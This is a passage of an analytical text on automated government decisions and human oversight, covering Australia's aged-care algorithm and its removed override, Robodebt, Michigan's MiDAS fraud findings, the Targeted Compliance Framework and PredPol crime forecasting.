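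In October 2025 the department prepared answers to questions that assessment organisations might ask. One question was how anybody could know that the algorithm would be right once assessors could no longer apply clinical judgement to the result. The suggested answer was that the algorithm was "built on data from over 22,000 assessments". That described the source of the data, but Taylor Fry had not examined whether the results were good enough to use without a human decision.

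By then the department had data from beyond the trial, and it later said it had used over 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25 to revise the algorithm. These would have helped it see how a change moved people between funding levels. To show that the levels were right, it would also have needed to compare them with other evidence, such as the judgement of independent clinicians who had met the same people, or what happened to those people later. Open Forum reports that no studies have examined how well integrated assessments of this kind predict the services people use or how they fare.

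### How the override disappeared

Assessors had expected to be able to correct the result. According to Liao, early guidance from the department promised them an override function. HelloCare (2026) quotes Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, as calling the final system a fundamental betrayal of what the group intended.

Officials told the Senate that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Assessors seem to have learned of it much later. The department planned to send them the new edition of their manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the tool took effect, and prepared a script for calls to their managers. According to the script, if the tool put somebody at level 5, the assessor would accept level 5. The department's legal reason was that the Rules prescribe the criteria for each level and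 do not allow an assessor to recommend a different level. Since the government had written the Rules, this explains the instruction to assessors but not the decision to remove the override.

The button stayed in the software. Assessors may use it to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care, but not to move a person from level 3 to level 4. When they use it, the system prompts them for a reason. The department planned to monitor how each organisation used the button and to raise any misuse through contract management, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first.

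This wasted a useful source of information. A list of cases in which assessors wanted a different level, with their reasons, would have helped the department find faults in the calculation. The department could have compiled it with little extra work, because the software already collected the reasons. If a hundred assessors had typed "motor neurone disease" in the first month, officials would have learned of the problem without a public campaign. Instead, the department invited feedback by email, and when senators asked how often delegates had challenged a result, officials could not answer.

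### The government's reasons

Pugh told the Senate that the old system was not working because assessors had too much discretion. People with similar clinical needs got very different packages depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, between 20 and 25 percent of approved packages were at the highest of the old system's four levels, but the share was as high as 60 percent in some jurisdictions.

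Differences in need could explain some of this gap, since one region may have older or sicker applicants than another, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. The Dutch grants office had the same problem on a smaller scale, and a frail woman in Perth has a fair complaint if she would have got twice as much care in Hobart. Officials could strengthen their case by comparing people with the same recorded answers. If packages still differed widely between regions, assessors were applying different standards or using facts that the form lacked. The department could begin to distinguish between these explanations by checking whether people with larger packages used the extra care and stayed out of hospital longer.

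The tool gives the same level to everybody with the same answers, but assessors may still answer differently about the same person. In the trial, assessors said that the form did not clearly explain "with some help". If one assessor ticks that box for a man who needs reminding to wash and another ticks "without help", his level may depend on who visits. This discretion is harder for an auditor to see than an override, because it leaves no record that anyone exercised it.

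Pugh also argued that discretion led to waste. People on the old packages had built up A$4 billion in unspent funds, which he took as a sign that assessors sometimes gave out more than people needed. He is probably partly right, but money also goes unspent when no provider has staff available or when a cautious person saves some for an emergency. Nobody can tell from the total which assessments were too generous.

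The department has also said that funding is limited. This is a good reason to be wary of letting assessors raise funding levels freely. Like the caseworker in the worked example, an assessor sees only her own clients and not the people who would go short, so sympathy will usually lead her to raise her clients' funding. But a limited budget does not require a ban on overrides. The government could cap their total cost, or give each organisation a small reserve for raising some levels, so that assessors would have to save their requests for the clients who most needed them.

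A ban may also encourage assessors to change the answers, as the American caseworkers did with foster children's CANS scores. An assessor who thinks level 4 is too low could describe a client as a little frailer than she is. If many assessors did this, the clients of honest assessors would be at a disadvantage.

### What the reviews can show

A client who disagrees with a level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. The department's prepared answers mention no similar process for assessors. A delegate can request a correction within 42 days if someone made an error in the assessment, but an accurate form that leads to a bad result may not count as an error. An assessor who is sure the level is wrong may have to rely on the client to ask for reconsideration.

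At the Senate hearing, Pugh said that the department had received about 800 requests for review since November 2025. It had finalised 181 of them and changed the decision in 24, or 13 percent. Liao reports that the total had reached 989 by early June 2026, compared with 170 requests in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system.

| Outcome by early June 2026 | Requests |
|---|---|
| Department upheld the decision | 92 |
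| Department varied the decision or set it aside | 132 |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |
| Finalised, outcome not given | 65 |
| Not yet finalised | 383 |

On these figures, the department changed the decision in 22 percent of the review requests it had finalised, but that total includes requests from people who withdrew or had no right to a review. Among the 224 requests known to have ended with the department upholding or changing the decision, it changed 59 percent.

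Neither percentage measures how often the tool is wrong. People ask for a review because they think they have been badly treated, so the error rate among them should be much higher than the overall rate. But many frail people with a poor result will never ask. If assessments continued at the previous year's pace of over 200,000, fewer than one in a hundred led to a request.

The figures also do not show what the reviewers changed. Since the Rules tie the level to the answers, a reviewer presumably has to find an error in the answers to change the level. That would help a client whom the assessor had misheard on the phone, but not someone whose answers were accurate and whose level was still too low. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, raised this possibility when the department stressed the importance of what assessors entered, saying that the input might be right and the output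 "entirely wrong".

### The Ombudsman and the Senate

In April 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government agencies, began investigating complaints about the aged care tool. The investigation did not cover the algorithm itself at that stage, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). The charity MND Australia argued that it should in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026).

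The report came out on 26 October. Its main finding, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), was that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The department had not adequately explained to the public how answers led to results. It had also failed to comply with two recommendations from the inquiry into Robodebt, the country's automated welfare debt scheme. One was about explaining automated decisions, and the other was about having a body to audit them.

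The Ombudsman said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, a department official had written in an email that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both were partly right, because a statistician could check the tool's few layers of rules and regression equations in an afternoon, but only if she had the equations. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, and the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a person's result.

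The investigation did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, but the Ombudsman noted that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. So the report is good evidence that the department removed a safeguard without explaining the system properly. It does not show whether assessors would do better than the algorithm if they could overrule it.

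The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department noted the recommendation and pointed to an escalation process it had introduced for complex cases. Liao explains that assessors can use that process to change what goes into the system, but the algorithm still sets the funding.

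A Senate committee reached a similar view in November. It recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithm and that the government review how much people pay towards their care, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) adds that the committee, in its interim report, blamed flawed scoring for delays that put people into hospital or residential care too early.

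That causal claim is hard to establish because there were other problems at the same time. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, long waits, rising prices and the design of co-payments as things that can speed up an older person's decline. In October 2025, before the tool took effect, about 113,000 people were waiting for an assessment. If a woman waits months for help, gets too little of it and then goes into a nursing home, both failures may have contributed, and no one has separated their effects.

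Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, has introduced a bill to let qualified assessors change the result. It would also give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believe the algorithm got it wrong. According to the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the Senate has passed a bill to restore human decisions and the government is blocking it in the lower house. The government plans to allow reviews in exceptional circumstances from January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms should report in the first half of that year.

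How much the new route helps will depend on who can use it. If assessors can refer a case on the day they see the result, their knowledge of the client may again influence the outcome. If the client has to apply, the route will mostly help people who have the energy to contest the result or a relative who can do it for them.

### Arkansas

Arkansas made a similar change in 2016 to a Medicaid programme that provides home care for disabled and older people. Nurses had used their own judgement to decide how many hours of help each person needed. Under the new system they still interviewed each person, but an algorithm sorted people into groups by their answers, and the group determined the hours. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the algorithm cut the help given to Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32.

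In one of Lecher's examples, an assessor answered a question about foot problems by recording none for an amputee. The answer was correct but useless, since anyone in the room could see that this person needed more help than someone with two healthy feet. That knowledge was not tacit, but the question on the form was the wrong one for recording it.

Other failures were software errors. The company that installed the system used a version that did not account for diabetes, and a separate coding mistake about cerebral palsy produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly by lowering their hours. A nurse did not need to understand the code to see that a woman who needed help to get out of bed had not become more independent since the previous year. But Arkansas had removed the kind of check that Allegheny County's call screeners provided, and the errors came to light through lawsuits brought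 with the help of Legal Aid of Arkansas.

A federal court found in 2016 that the state had not properly explained the cuts to the people affected. In 2018 a state judge struck down the rule that had introduced the algorithm, because officials had not given the public adequate notice of it. Both rulings were about procedure, so neither settled whether nurses or an algorithm should set the hours. The state moved to a different standardised assessment in 2019.

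Australia has written most of its calculation into the Rules, which gives it a firmer legal basis. This makes a challenge like the one in Arkansas harder to win and also means officials cannot restore the override simply by reissuing the manual.

### Disability budgets

According to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, is moving towards a similar system. Computer-guided planning tools would generate a budget after someone has assessed a person's needs. Critics already call this "robo-planning".

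The change is coming while the government tries to slow the scheme's spending. In August 2026 parliament was debating a wider reform bill that largely kept cuts from the May budget, which had forecast savings of A$37.8 billion over four years. SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reported that the bill would probably pass that week with opposition support. The pressure to limit spending may make officials reluctant to let planners raise a budget that the tool has set too low.

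## Welfare debts and penalties: automation in place of case officers' enquiries

Home-care assessors in Australia talk to the person before the algorithm runs, although they cannot change its result. Under Robodebt, the government removed most of this contact. Between 2015 and 2019 it told hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients that they owed it money, often without checking with their employers.

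An agency that automates debts and penalties can miscalculate amounts, stop making the enquiries needed to establish the facts, or leave out a choice that the law gives its officials. Australia's Robodebt scheme miscalculated debts and dropped enquiries. Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making enquiries when it automated its fraud findings. In Australia's later penalty system for job seekers, officials still made enquiries, but the software had no step for exercising a discretion that parliament had given them.

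### How officers used to check a debt

Most of the evidence about Robodebt comes from a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes the inquiry's report at length. The Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare office Centrelink, paid benefits that depended on what a person earned each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings while they received benefits, and the department compared these reports with the earnings figures employers gave the tax office.

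A mismatch used to start an enquiry. A compliance officer examined the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, used legal powers to get information from the employer. Payslips or payroll records could then show which fortnights the person had worked. Officers sometimes averaged a person's income over a period, but only in limited circumstances and often because the recipient agreed that the average was about right.

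This method was slow. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files for each financial year, according to the extracts from Self Employed Australia. The department had found 866,857 possible overpayments for the three years from 2010–11, so at that rate officers would have reviewed about 7 percent of them. The government had good reason to want a faster method, and data matching is a sensible way to decide whom to ask.

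It was less sensible to assume that the other 93 percent contained debts on the same scale. The commission thought the files already reviewed had probably yielded most of the overpayments for those years. This is a version of the selective labels problem, since an agency that reviews its most promising files first will find less in the rest.

### Income averaging

Robodebt was a rules-based algorithm. It compared the earnings a recipient had reported to the department with the tax office figure. Where they differed, the department told the recipient to explain the difference online. If the recipient accepted the tax office figure, failed to explain the difference or did not reply, the system divided the earnings evenly among the fortnights under review and recalculated the benefit. It treated any overpayment as a debt and could add a 10 percent penalty.

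In an illustrative case with simplified rules, a woman earns A$26,000 over 13 fortnights and claims no benefit while she is working. She then loses her job and spends 13 fortnights with no earnings, on a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly earnings above A$150.

| Per fortnight (A$) | In work, 13 fortnights | On benefit, 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
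| Actual earnings | 2,000 | 0 |
| Averaged earnings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit she received | 0 | 500 |
| Benefit due on her actual earnings | None claimed | 500 |
| Benefit due on her averaged earnings | None claimed | 75 |

On the averaged figures, her benefit should have been lower by (1,000 − 150) × 0.5 = A$425 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$5,525, which the penalty would raise to A$6,077.50, although she owes nothing.

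The department often averaged earnings over whatever period of employment the employer had reported, so accurate dates would have protected this woman, but not a casual worker who stayed on one employer's books all year, worked in only half the fortnights and claimed benefit in the others. Averaging can also miss real debts. Under the same rules, someone who earns A$300 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should lose A$75 of benefit. Her average is A$150, at which she would lose no benefit, so if she hid the A$300, averaging will not reveal the debt.

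The Conversation article *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, whose author wrote an expert report for the commission, points out that income averaging works particularly badly for students because the tax and academic years do not coincide. An Australian student who finishes in December and starts work in January spends half the tax year studying and half working, like the woman in the example.

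A better formula would not have solved this problem, because an annual total does not show when a person earned the money. Hayek made the same complaint about statistics in general. To do the sum correctly, the department had to ask somebody when the income was earned.

### Who had to prove the facts

Robodebt shifted the work of obtaining earnings information from department officers, who could legally compel employers to provide it, to welfare recipients, who had no such power. Recipients had to show what they had earned in particular fortnights as much as five years earlier, although nobody had warned them at the time that they might need to. A former shop assistant, for example, depended on the shop still existing and having kept its records.

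Little of the missing knowledge was tacit. The dates of a job and the pay for each fortnight are simple facts that either had not been recorded or, in some cases, were already in the department's files.

The proposal that went to ministers in March 2015 did not mention averaging and promised "no change to how income is assessed". The department then ran a pilot, and the commission calculated from its results that about 60 percent of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, because they were based on averaging.

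### What staff warned, and what happened to the warnings

Compliance officers could sometimes see the errors from evidence in their files. In early 2016 one of them, Colleen Taylor, wrote to her supervisor and to the department's Compliance Help Desk. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes her complaint that the department was asking staff to "ignore evidence that no debt exists". Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *If the RoboDebt Internal Whistleblower Had Gone Public* reports that she took a detailed account to the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, in 2017. Taylor retired in the middle of that year, and The Canberra Times reports that her warnings had gone unheeded.

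*Robodebt whistleblower alleges workplace mistreatment* (Neilson, 2026) reports that another officer, Jeannie-Marie Blake, is suing the Commonwealth over how managers treated her. Blake alleges that in mid-2016 she told her team leader it was wrong to average the pay of casual workers whose earnings varied. The leader allegedly replied that she could carry on, ask for a transfer or find a job outside the public service. Blake also says that managers checked more of her work after she gave evidence to the commission. The Commonwealth denies receiving her concerns about whether the scheme was lawful.

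A third route was the press. In January 2017 a long-serving Centrelink worker told a journalist that colleagues had warned the department about incorrect debts. Within 15 minutes of hearing of this, the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, had dictated comments for the journalist that did not address incorrect debts. He also asked Campbell to call him about the allegations.

A summary of the whistleblower's complaint listed five faults, such as counting some income twice when the system misidentified an employer and including income that should not have counted at all. According to the summary, officers were also "not allowed to check the results" against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided. If so, an officer who knew that a debt was false could not correct it or get the rule changed. The department dismissed the claims as incorrect in a media statement, but it was also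 introducing a manual check, which the commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the concerns were valid.

The commission found that managers judged the scheme by how many reviews it completed and how much money it saved. Throughout 2016 they left the staff's concerns out of their briefings to the minister. Some people died by suicide after they were told they owed money. Each death may have led to a review of that person's case, but none prompted a review of the scheme.

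A better way for staff to report problems to their superiors might therefore have achieved little by itself. Senior officials had the pilot results, and by 2017 Tudge knew that the scheme was sending inaccurate debt notices, according to the extracts from Self Employed Australia. Staff had told their superiors the truth, but the people with the power to stop the scheme were under pressure to deliver savings.

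Outside scrutiny failed for a similar reason. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, the departments concealed legal advice from his office and misled it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, reported that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officers of another department while they were preparing the 2015 proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission cleared four other people and referred no one to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

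### Refunds and settlements

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that averaging, as the department used it, did not produce accurate results or comply with the law. By then the government had refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and written off debts of A$1.751 billion. Some of those people may have been overpaid, but averaging could not show which ones.

A separate inquiry examined whether public servants had broken their code of conduct. SBS News reports that the inquiry found 12 breaches by Campbell, 13 by her successor Renée Leon, and others by ten unnamed officials. Campbell's breaches included failing to respond adequately to whistleblowers' complaints, according to The New Daily (2024).

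The litigation continued after the commission reported. On 23 June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, of which about 125,000 people will share A$475 million. It adds to an earlier A$112 million agreement, which did not account for what the commission later uncovered. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. In September the government was preparing a law to exempt the compensation from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

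Several of the 57 recommendations made by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concerned frontline staff. The commission said that Services Australia, which has replaced the Department of Human Services, should consult them when designing and introducing new programmes, and that managers should have a process for reviewing and answering their feedback. It also recommended that the agency's senior executives spend some time in frontline jobs. This would cost little, and an executive who had to explain an averaged debt to a casual worker would probably have understood the fault quickly.

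### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. The state was short of money. Unemployment had peaked at 15.3 percent after the 2008 crisis, and by 2010 the agency owed the federal government US$3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan (2024).

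MiDAS issued findings of fraud rather than risk scores, and the agency then automatically imposed large fines and penalties. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged failing to have a person check the computer's conclusions.

An enquiry matters even more for fraud than for a debt, because fraud depends on intent. When records conflict, the claimant may have lied or misread a question, or her employer may have made a mistake. An official who phoned them both would have a fair chance of finding out which, but one who only checked the same two records would do little better than the computer.

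MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state reviewed some of them and found the system had been wrong 93 percent of the time. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, that rate applies to findings made without human review, so multiplying it by all 53,633 cases could give the wrong total. At the time of that article, the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 findings were false, close to two in five of all those flagged, and was still checking others.

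Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports a separate figure from the state auditor, that fraud findings were upheld in only 8 percent of appeals. This covers only appealed cases, so, like the review figures for Australian home care, it is not an error rate for the whole system. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not given people proper notice of the accusations, so some could not appeal in time.

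The agency also ran MiDAS on older claims. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports that a state lawyer told a court the agency had gone back six years. As with Robodebt, people had to defend themselves over periods for which they had little reason to keep papers.

The United Auto Workers union, the Sugar Law Center and several claimants settled their lawsuit with the agency in February 2017, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). In Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency, a class action filed in 2015, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the claimants were entitled to monetary compensation, and the state settled that October for US$20 million, as Michigan Public (2022) reports. A court gave final approval in January 2024.

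Many of those accused got nothing from this settlement, which covered only people whose pay or other assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015. The lawyers' list of eligible people had about 8,100 names, compared with about 40,000 people whom the system had accused, according to the AI Incident Database. The settlement averages roughly US$2,500 per person on the list, before legal fees.

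### A discretion that existed only in law

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss appointments or fail to do other required tasks, such as applying for enough jobs. It does not need to guess anyone's earnings. Its rules are fixed, but people make several of the judgements along the way. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how it works.

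| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Did the job seeker have a valid reason for missing a task? | Usually a private employment services provider |
| After five demerit points, can she manage the tasks in her plan? | An official at Services Australia |
| Once in the "penalty zone", did she have a reasonable excuse for a new failure? | An official at Services Australia |
| After a third such failure, should she lose her payment? | By law an official, but in practice the software |

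Until April 2022, the law required the government to cancel the payment if the official rejected the excuse for a third failure. Parliament then changed "must" cancel to "may" cancel, so an official could decide that cancellation was the wrong response. The government's explanatory papers gave the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but comes in later that day.

When an official recorded that a job seeker had no reasonable excuse, the system cancelled the payment immediately. The Ombudsman found that officials did not consider whether to cancel it, because neither their procedures nor the system had changed. If an official knew of a reason for leniency, her only obvious way to act on it was to accept an excuse she did not believe. The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were unlawful.

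The mistake began during drafting, when the employment department's policy team assumed that its lawyers understood the automated process, and the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording did. Both thought the amendment would only give existing practice a better legal basis. Services Australia, which ran the process, came close to finding the problem in April 2021, when it asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. The department replied that it did not intend to change any processes, and the Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia pursued the matter.

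Later checks missed the error because they relied on the same assumption. An auditor who compares a wrong decision with the department's instructions will pass it if the instructions contain the same error. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else, and the department took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*.

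The second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), counts 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. Another 45 people lost payments automatically after the pause, under a different section of the law. After each cancellation, the person went four weeks without benefit and had to apply again.

The automation is harder to excuse here than in Robodebt because there were far fewer cases. The 985 cancellations over 27 months averaged about 36 a month for the whole country, so a few officials could have considered each one carefully. The government could not easily have sent an officer to investigate each of Robodebt's 866,857 mismatches.

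The people affected also had circumstances that an official might have weighed. First Nations people made up 46 percent of them, compared with an average of 16 percent of those using the main employment service. Almost a quarter had an indicator of vulnerability on file, such as homelessness, mental illness or poor literacy. An official could have read these entries without meeting the person. These figures do not show how many payments officials would have spared, because nobody exercised the discretion in any of the cases.

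By 1 December 2025 the department had recommended compensation for 651 people, and 604 had received a total of A$872,963.80. The average payment was about A$1,445, or roughly four weeks' benefit at the lowest rate the Ombudsman lists, so the payments probably covered little beyond the missing benefit. The Ombudsman thought the department should also consider other losses, and he called its approach unfair because people who wanted more had to find old records to support a claim. As under Robodebt, job seekers had to produce evidence because of an error the government had made.

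The department accepted the recommendations addressed to it. The government has since promised A$44 million to repair the framework, largely for human decision-makers who will consider individual circumstances, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). InnovationAus' *Australia's automated compliance tech a global outlier* reports that Australia relied on automation far more than the four countries an assurance review compared it with: New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. Those countries used it mostly for analysis rather than enforcement.

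Adding a decision-maker will not be enough. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that employment services providers, who deal with most job seekers directly, pass on too little information for Services Australia to investigate a failure properly. An official who receives only a record of a missed morning appointment will not know that the job seeker turned up that afternoon.

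## Policing: crime forecasts built from police records

Police forces have long decided where to patrol by looking at where crime happened before, and since about 2010 many have used software to do it. The software lists the places where offences are most likely in the next shift or the next few weeks. The forecasts described here come from statistical models, and officers do not have to follow them. Residents of listed streets will see more of the police, and people elsewhere may see less.

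The best-known product was PredPol, which grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing*, it became the most widely used software of its kind in the United States. In a 2014 survey cited in Motherboard's *Minority Retort*, 38 percent of American police representatives said their departments already used such technology. PredPol later changed its name to Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023.

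### How PredPol ranked city blocks

PredPol's developers borrowed their model from the study of earthquakes. An earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby, and a burglary similarly raises the chance of another one in the same block soon afterwards. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divided each police area into squares of 150 by 150 metres and calculated a crime rate for every square:

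λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the daily rate of recorded crime that the model predicts for the square at time t. The background rate, μ, reflects how much crime police recorded there over the past 365 days. Each tᵢ is the time of an earlier recorded crime in the square, and Σ adds up the contributions of these crimes. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω controls how quickly the extra risk fades.

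The program estimates μ, θ and ω from the records. It starts with a guess for each, calculates how likely each past crime is to have been an "aftershock" of an earlier one, adjusts the guesses to fit, and repeats this until the estimates barely change.

Suppose θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1, so the extra risk halves about every seven days. Square A has a low background rate but two recent burglaries, while Square B has a long record of crime but no recent burglaries.

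| Expected crimes a day | Square A | Square B |
|---|---|---|
| Background rate | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| From a burglary yesterday | 0.018 | – |
| From a burglary ten days ago | 0.007 | – |
| Forecast | 0.045 | 0.050 |

The two burglaries more than double the forecast for Square A, but Square B still ranks higher. In the trials, the program ranked the squares early each morning, and officers received a map of the top 20 at roll call. The list changed slowly. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, 97 percent of the squares on one day's list were on it again the next day, and 62 percent were on it 30 days later.

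### What a crime record leaves out

PredPol's software received the date, time, type and address of each crime. If yesterday's victim in Square A had not called the police, the forecast for that square would have been 0.027 instead of 0.045. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that all the crimes they tried to forecast are underreported. This matters little when comparing two ways of predicting recorded crime, but it affects residents who have given up calling the police, because their street will fall down the ranking.

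An address also doesn't show why a crime happened. One man might have committed both burglaries in Square A and been arrested this morning. A local officer who has heard about the arrest has good reason to think the danger has passed, but the forecast risk will still fall at its usual rate. Mohler and colleagues note that their model does not account for police interrupting a run of crimes. Residents may expect a dispute between two families to turn violent, but the dispute has no effect on the forecast until somebody records a crime.

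Most of this information is unrecorded rather than tacit, and a police force could collect some of it. Another method called risk terrain modelling scores places on features such as bars or empty buildings, which gives officers a possible cause to address as well as a location. The R Street Institute reports that the method reduced crime in several American cities when police combined it with measures tailored to each place.

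### The feedback loop

Patrols also change the records. Suppose drug dealing is equally common in two neighbourhoods, North and South, but by chance the police have recorded 11 offences in North and 10 in South. Each day a program sends the only available patrol to the neighbourhood with more recorded offences, and the patrol finds and records one offence there.

| Recorded offences after 100 days | North | South |
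|---|---|---|
| Only the patrol records offences | 111 | 10 |
| Residents of each neighbourhood also report one a day | 211 | 110 |

The patrol goes to North on the first day and never goes to South. Without reports from residents, North ends up looking 11 times as bad as South. PredPol used only the latest 365 days of data, so after a year South would appear to have no drug dealing. Residents' reports narrow the gap, but North still looks almost twice as bad and gets every patrol.

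*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) uses a mathematical model to prove that software can keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. The paper also finds that reports from the public weaken this feedback loop but cannot entirely remove it. Its remedy is to adjust the data before it reaches the software, roughly by giving less weight to offences patrols discover in places they visit more often. This can work only if every neighbourhood gets some patrols, because no correction can recover offences from a place officers never visit.

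HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) summarises the best-known demonstration with real records, in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on 2010 drug crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although estimates based on a national survey suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city than the police records were. PredPol replied to critics that its software used no data on race, but in a segregated city an address can provide much the same information.

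The Markup (2021) points out that the Oakland study did not use any predictions that PredPol had made for a police force. The study also simulated drug crime, which is close to the worst case for the feedback loop because buyers and sellers seldom report each other. In its Los Angeles trials, PredPol forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Victims report most of the recorded cases of those crimes, so the loop should have been much weaker there than in the Oakland simulation.

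Relying on officers' judgement instead of software would not end the feedback loop. An officer's sense of which streets are bad comes largely from the streets she has patrolled, and officers' own decisions produced the lopsided records in Oakland. A resident of South can better correct the error, since she sees the dealing on her street whether or not a patrol comes.

### Software against crime analysts

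Mohler and colleagues, who developed PredPol, tested the software against police crime analysts in Kent, in south-east England, and in Los Angeles. The analysts marked the map squares where they expected the most crime in the coming shift, and the software chose the same number of squares. The researchers then counted how many of the area's crimes fell inside each set. They used shifts for which officers had not received the map being tested, so that patrols based on it would not affect the result.

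The analysts could use any information they liked. The Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day on the task and relied mainly on intelligence about where prolific offenders and their associates lived and worked. The Los Angeles analysts mostly used maps of the past week's crimes, along with some street-level intelligence.

| Share of crimes inside the chosen squares | Software | Analyst | Count of the past seven days' crimes | Random choice |
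|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

The software correctly predicted between 1.4 and 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts. The analysts did not do statistically better than a simple count of the past week's crimes, which damages the case for human judgement more than the software's lead does. Even the Kent analyst, who had detailed knowledge of offenders, had no clear advantage over the count.

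One reason may be the format, which required the Kent analyst to place 80 squares a day and left two or three minutes for each. Across the trial areas, 8 to 19 percent of the analysts' squares were in places where police recorded none of the target crimes throughout the experiment. Mohler and colleagues suggest that the analysts were reaching the limits of their working memory. An analyst who knew that a particular burglar had just left prison might have had good grounds for placing three or four squares, but would still have had to fill in the rest.

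The analysts were also desk workers who used crime reports and intelligence files, not beat officers or residents, so the trial provides little evidence about what an officer learns on foot. It compared accuracy but did not apply the formal test of whether a person's judgement adds information to a model's. In Maidstone, only about 14 percent of the squares chosen by the analyst and the software overlapped. A police force could have checked whether the squares both chose were especially dangerous, or let the analyst change a few of the software's choices.

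Five of the paper's seven authors had a commercial interest in the outcome, two as co-founders of PredPol and three as members of its board of advisers. The other two worked for the police forces in the trials. The accuracy results are still fairly convincing because they rest on a simple count of crimes inside squares that both sides had chosen in advance.

### Patrols, crime and arrests

Predicting a burglary helps residents only if the police can then prevent it. In three Los Angeles divisions, Mohler and colleagues decided at random each day whether officers would get the software's map or the analyst's. The maps looked alike, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds. Officers went to the marked squares when they had time and decided for themselves what to do there.

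On days with the software's map, every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the squares was associated with about one fewer crime in the division. At average patrol levels, this came to 4.3 fewer crimes a week, or 7.4 percent. On days with the analyst's map, the estimated reduction was less than half as large and could have been due to chance.

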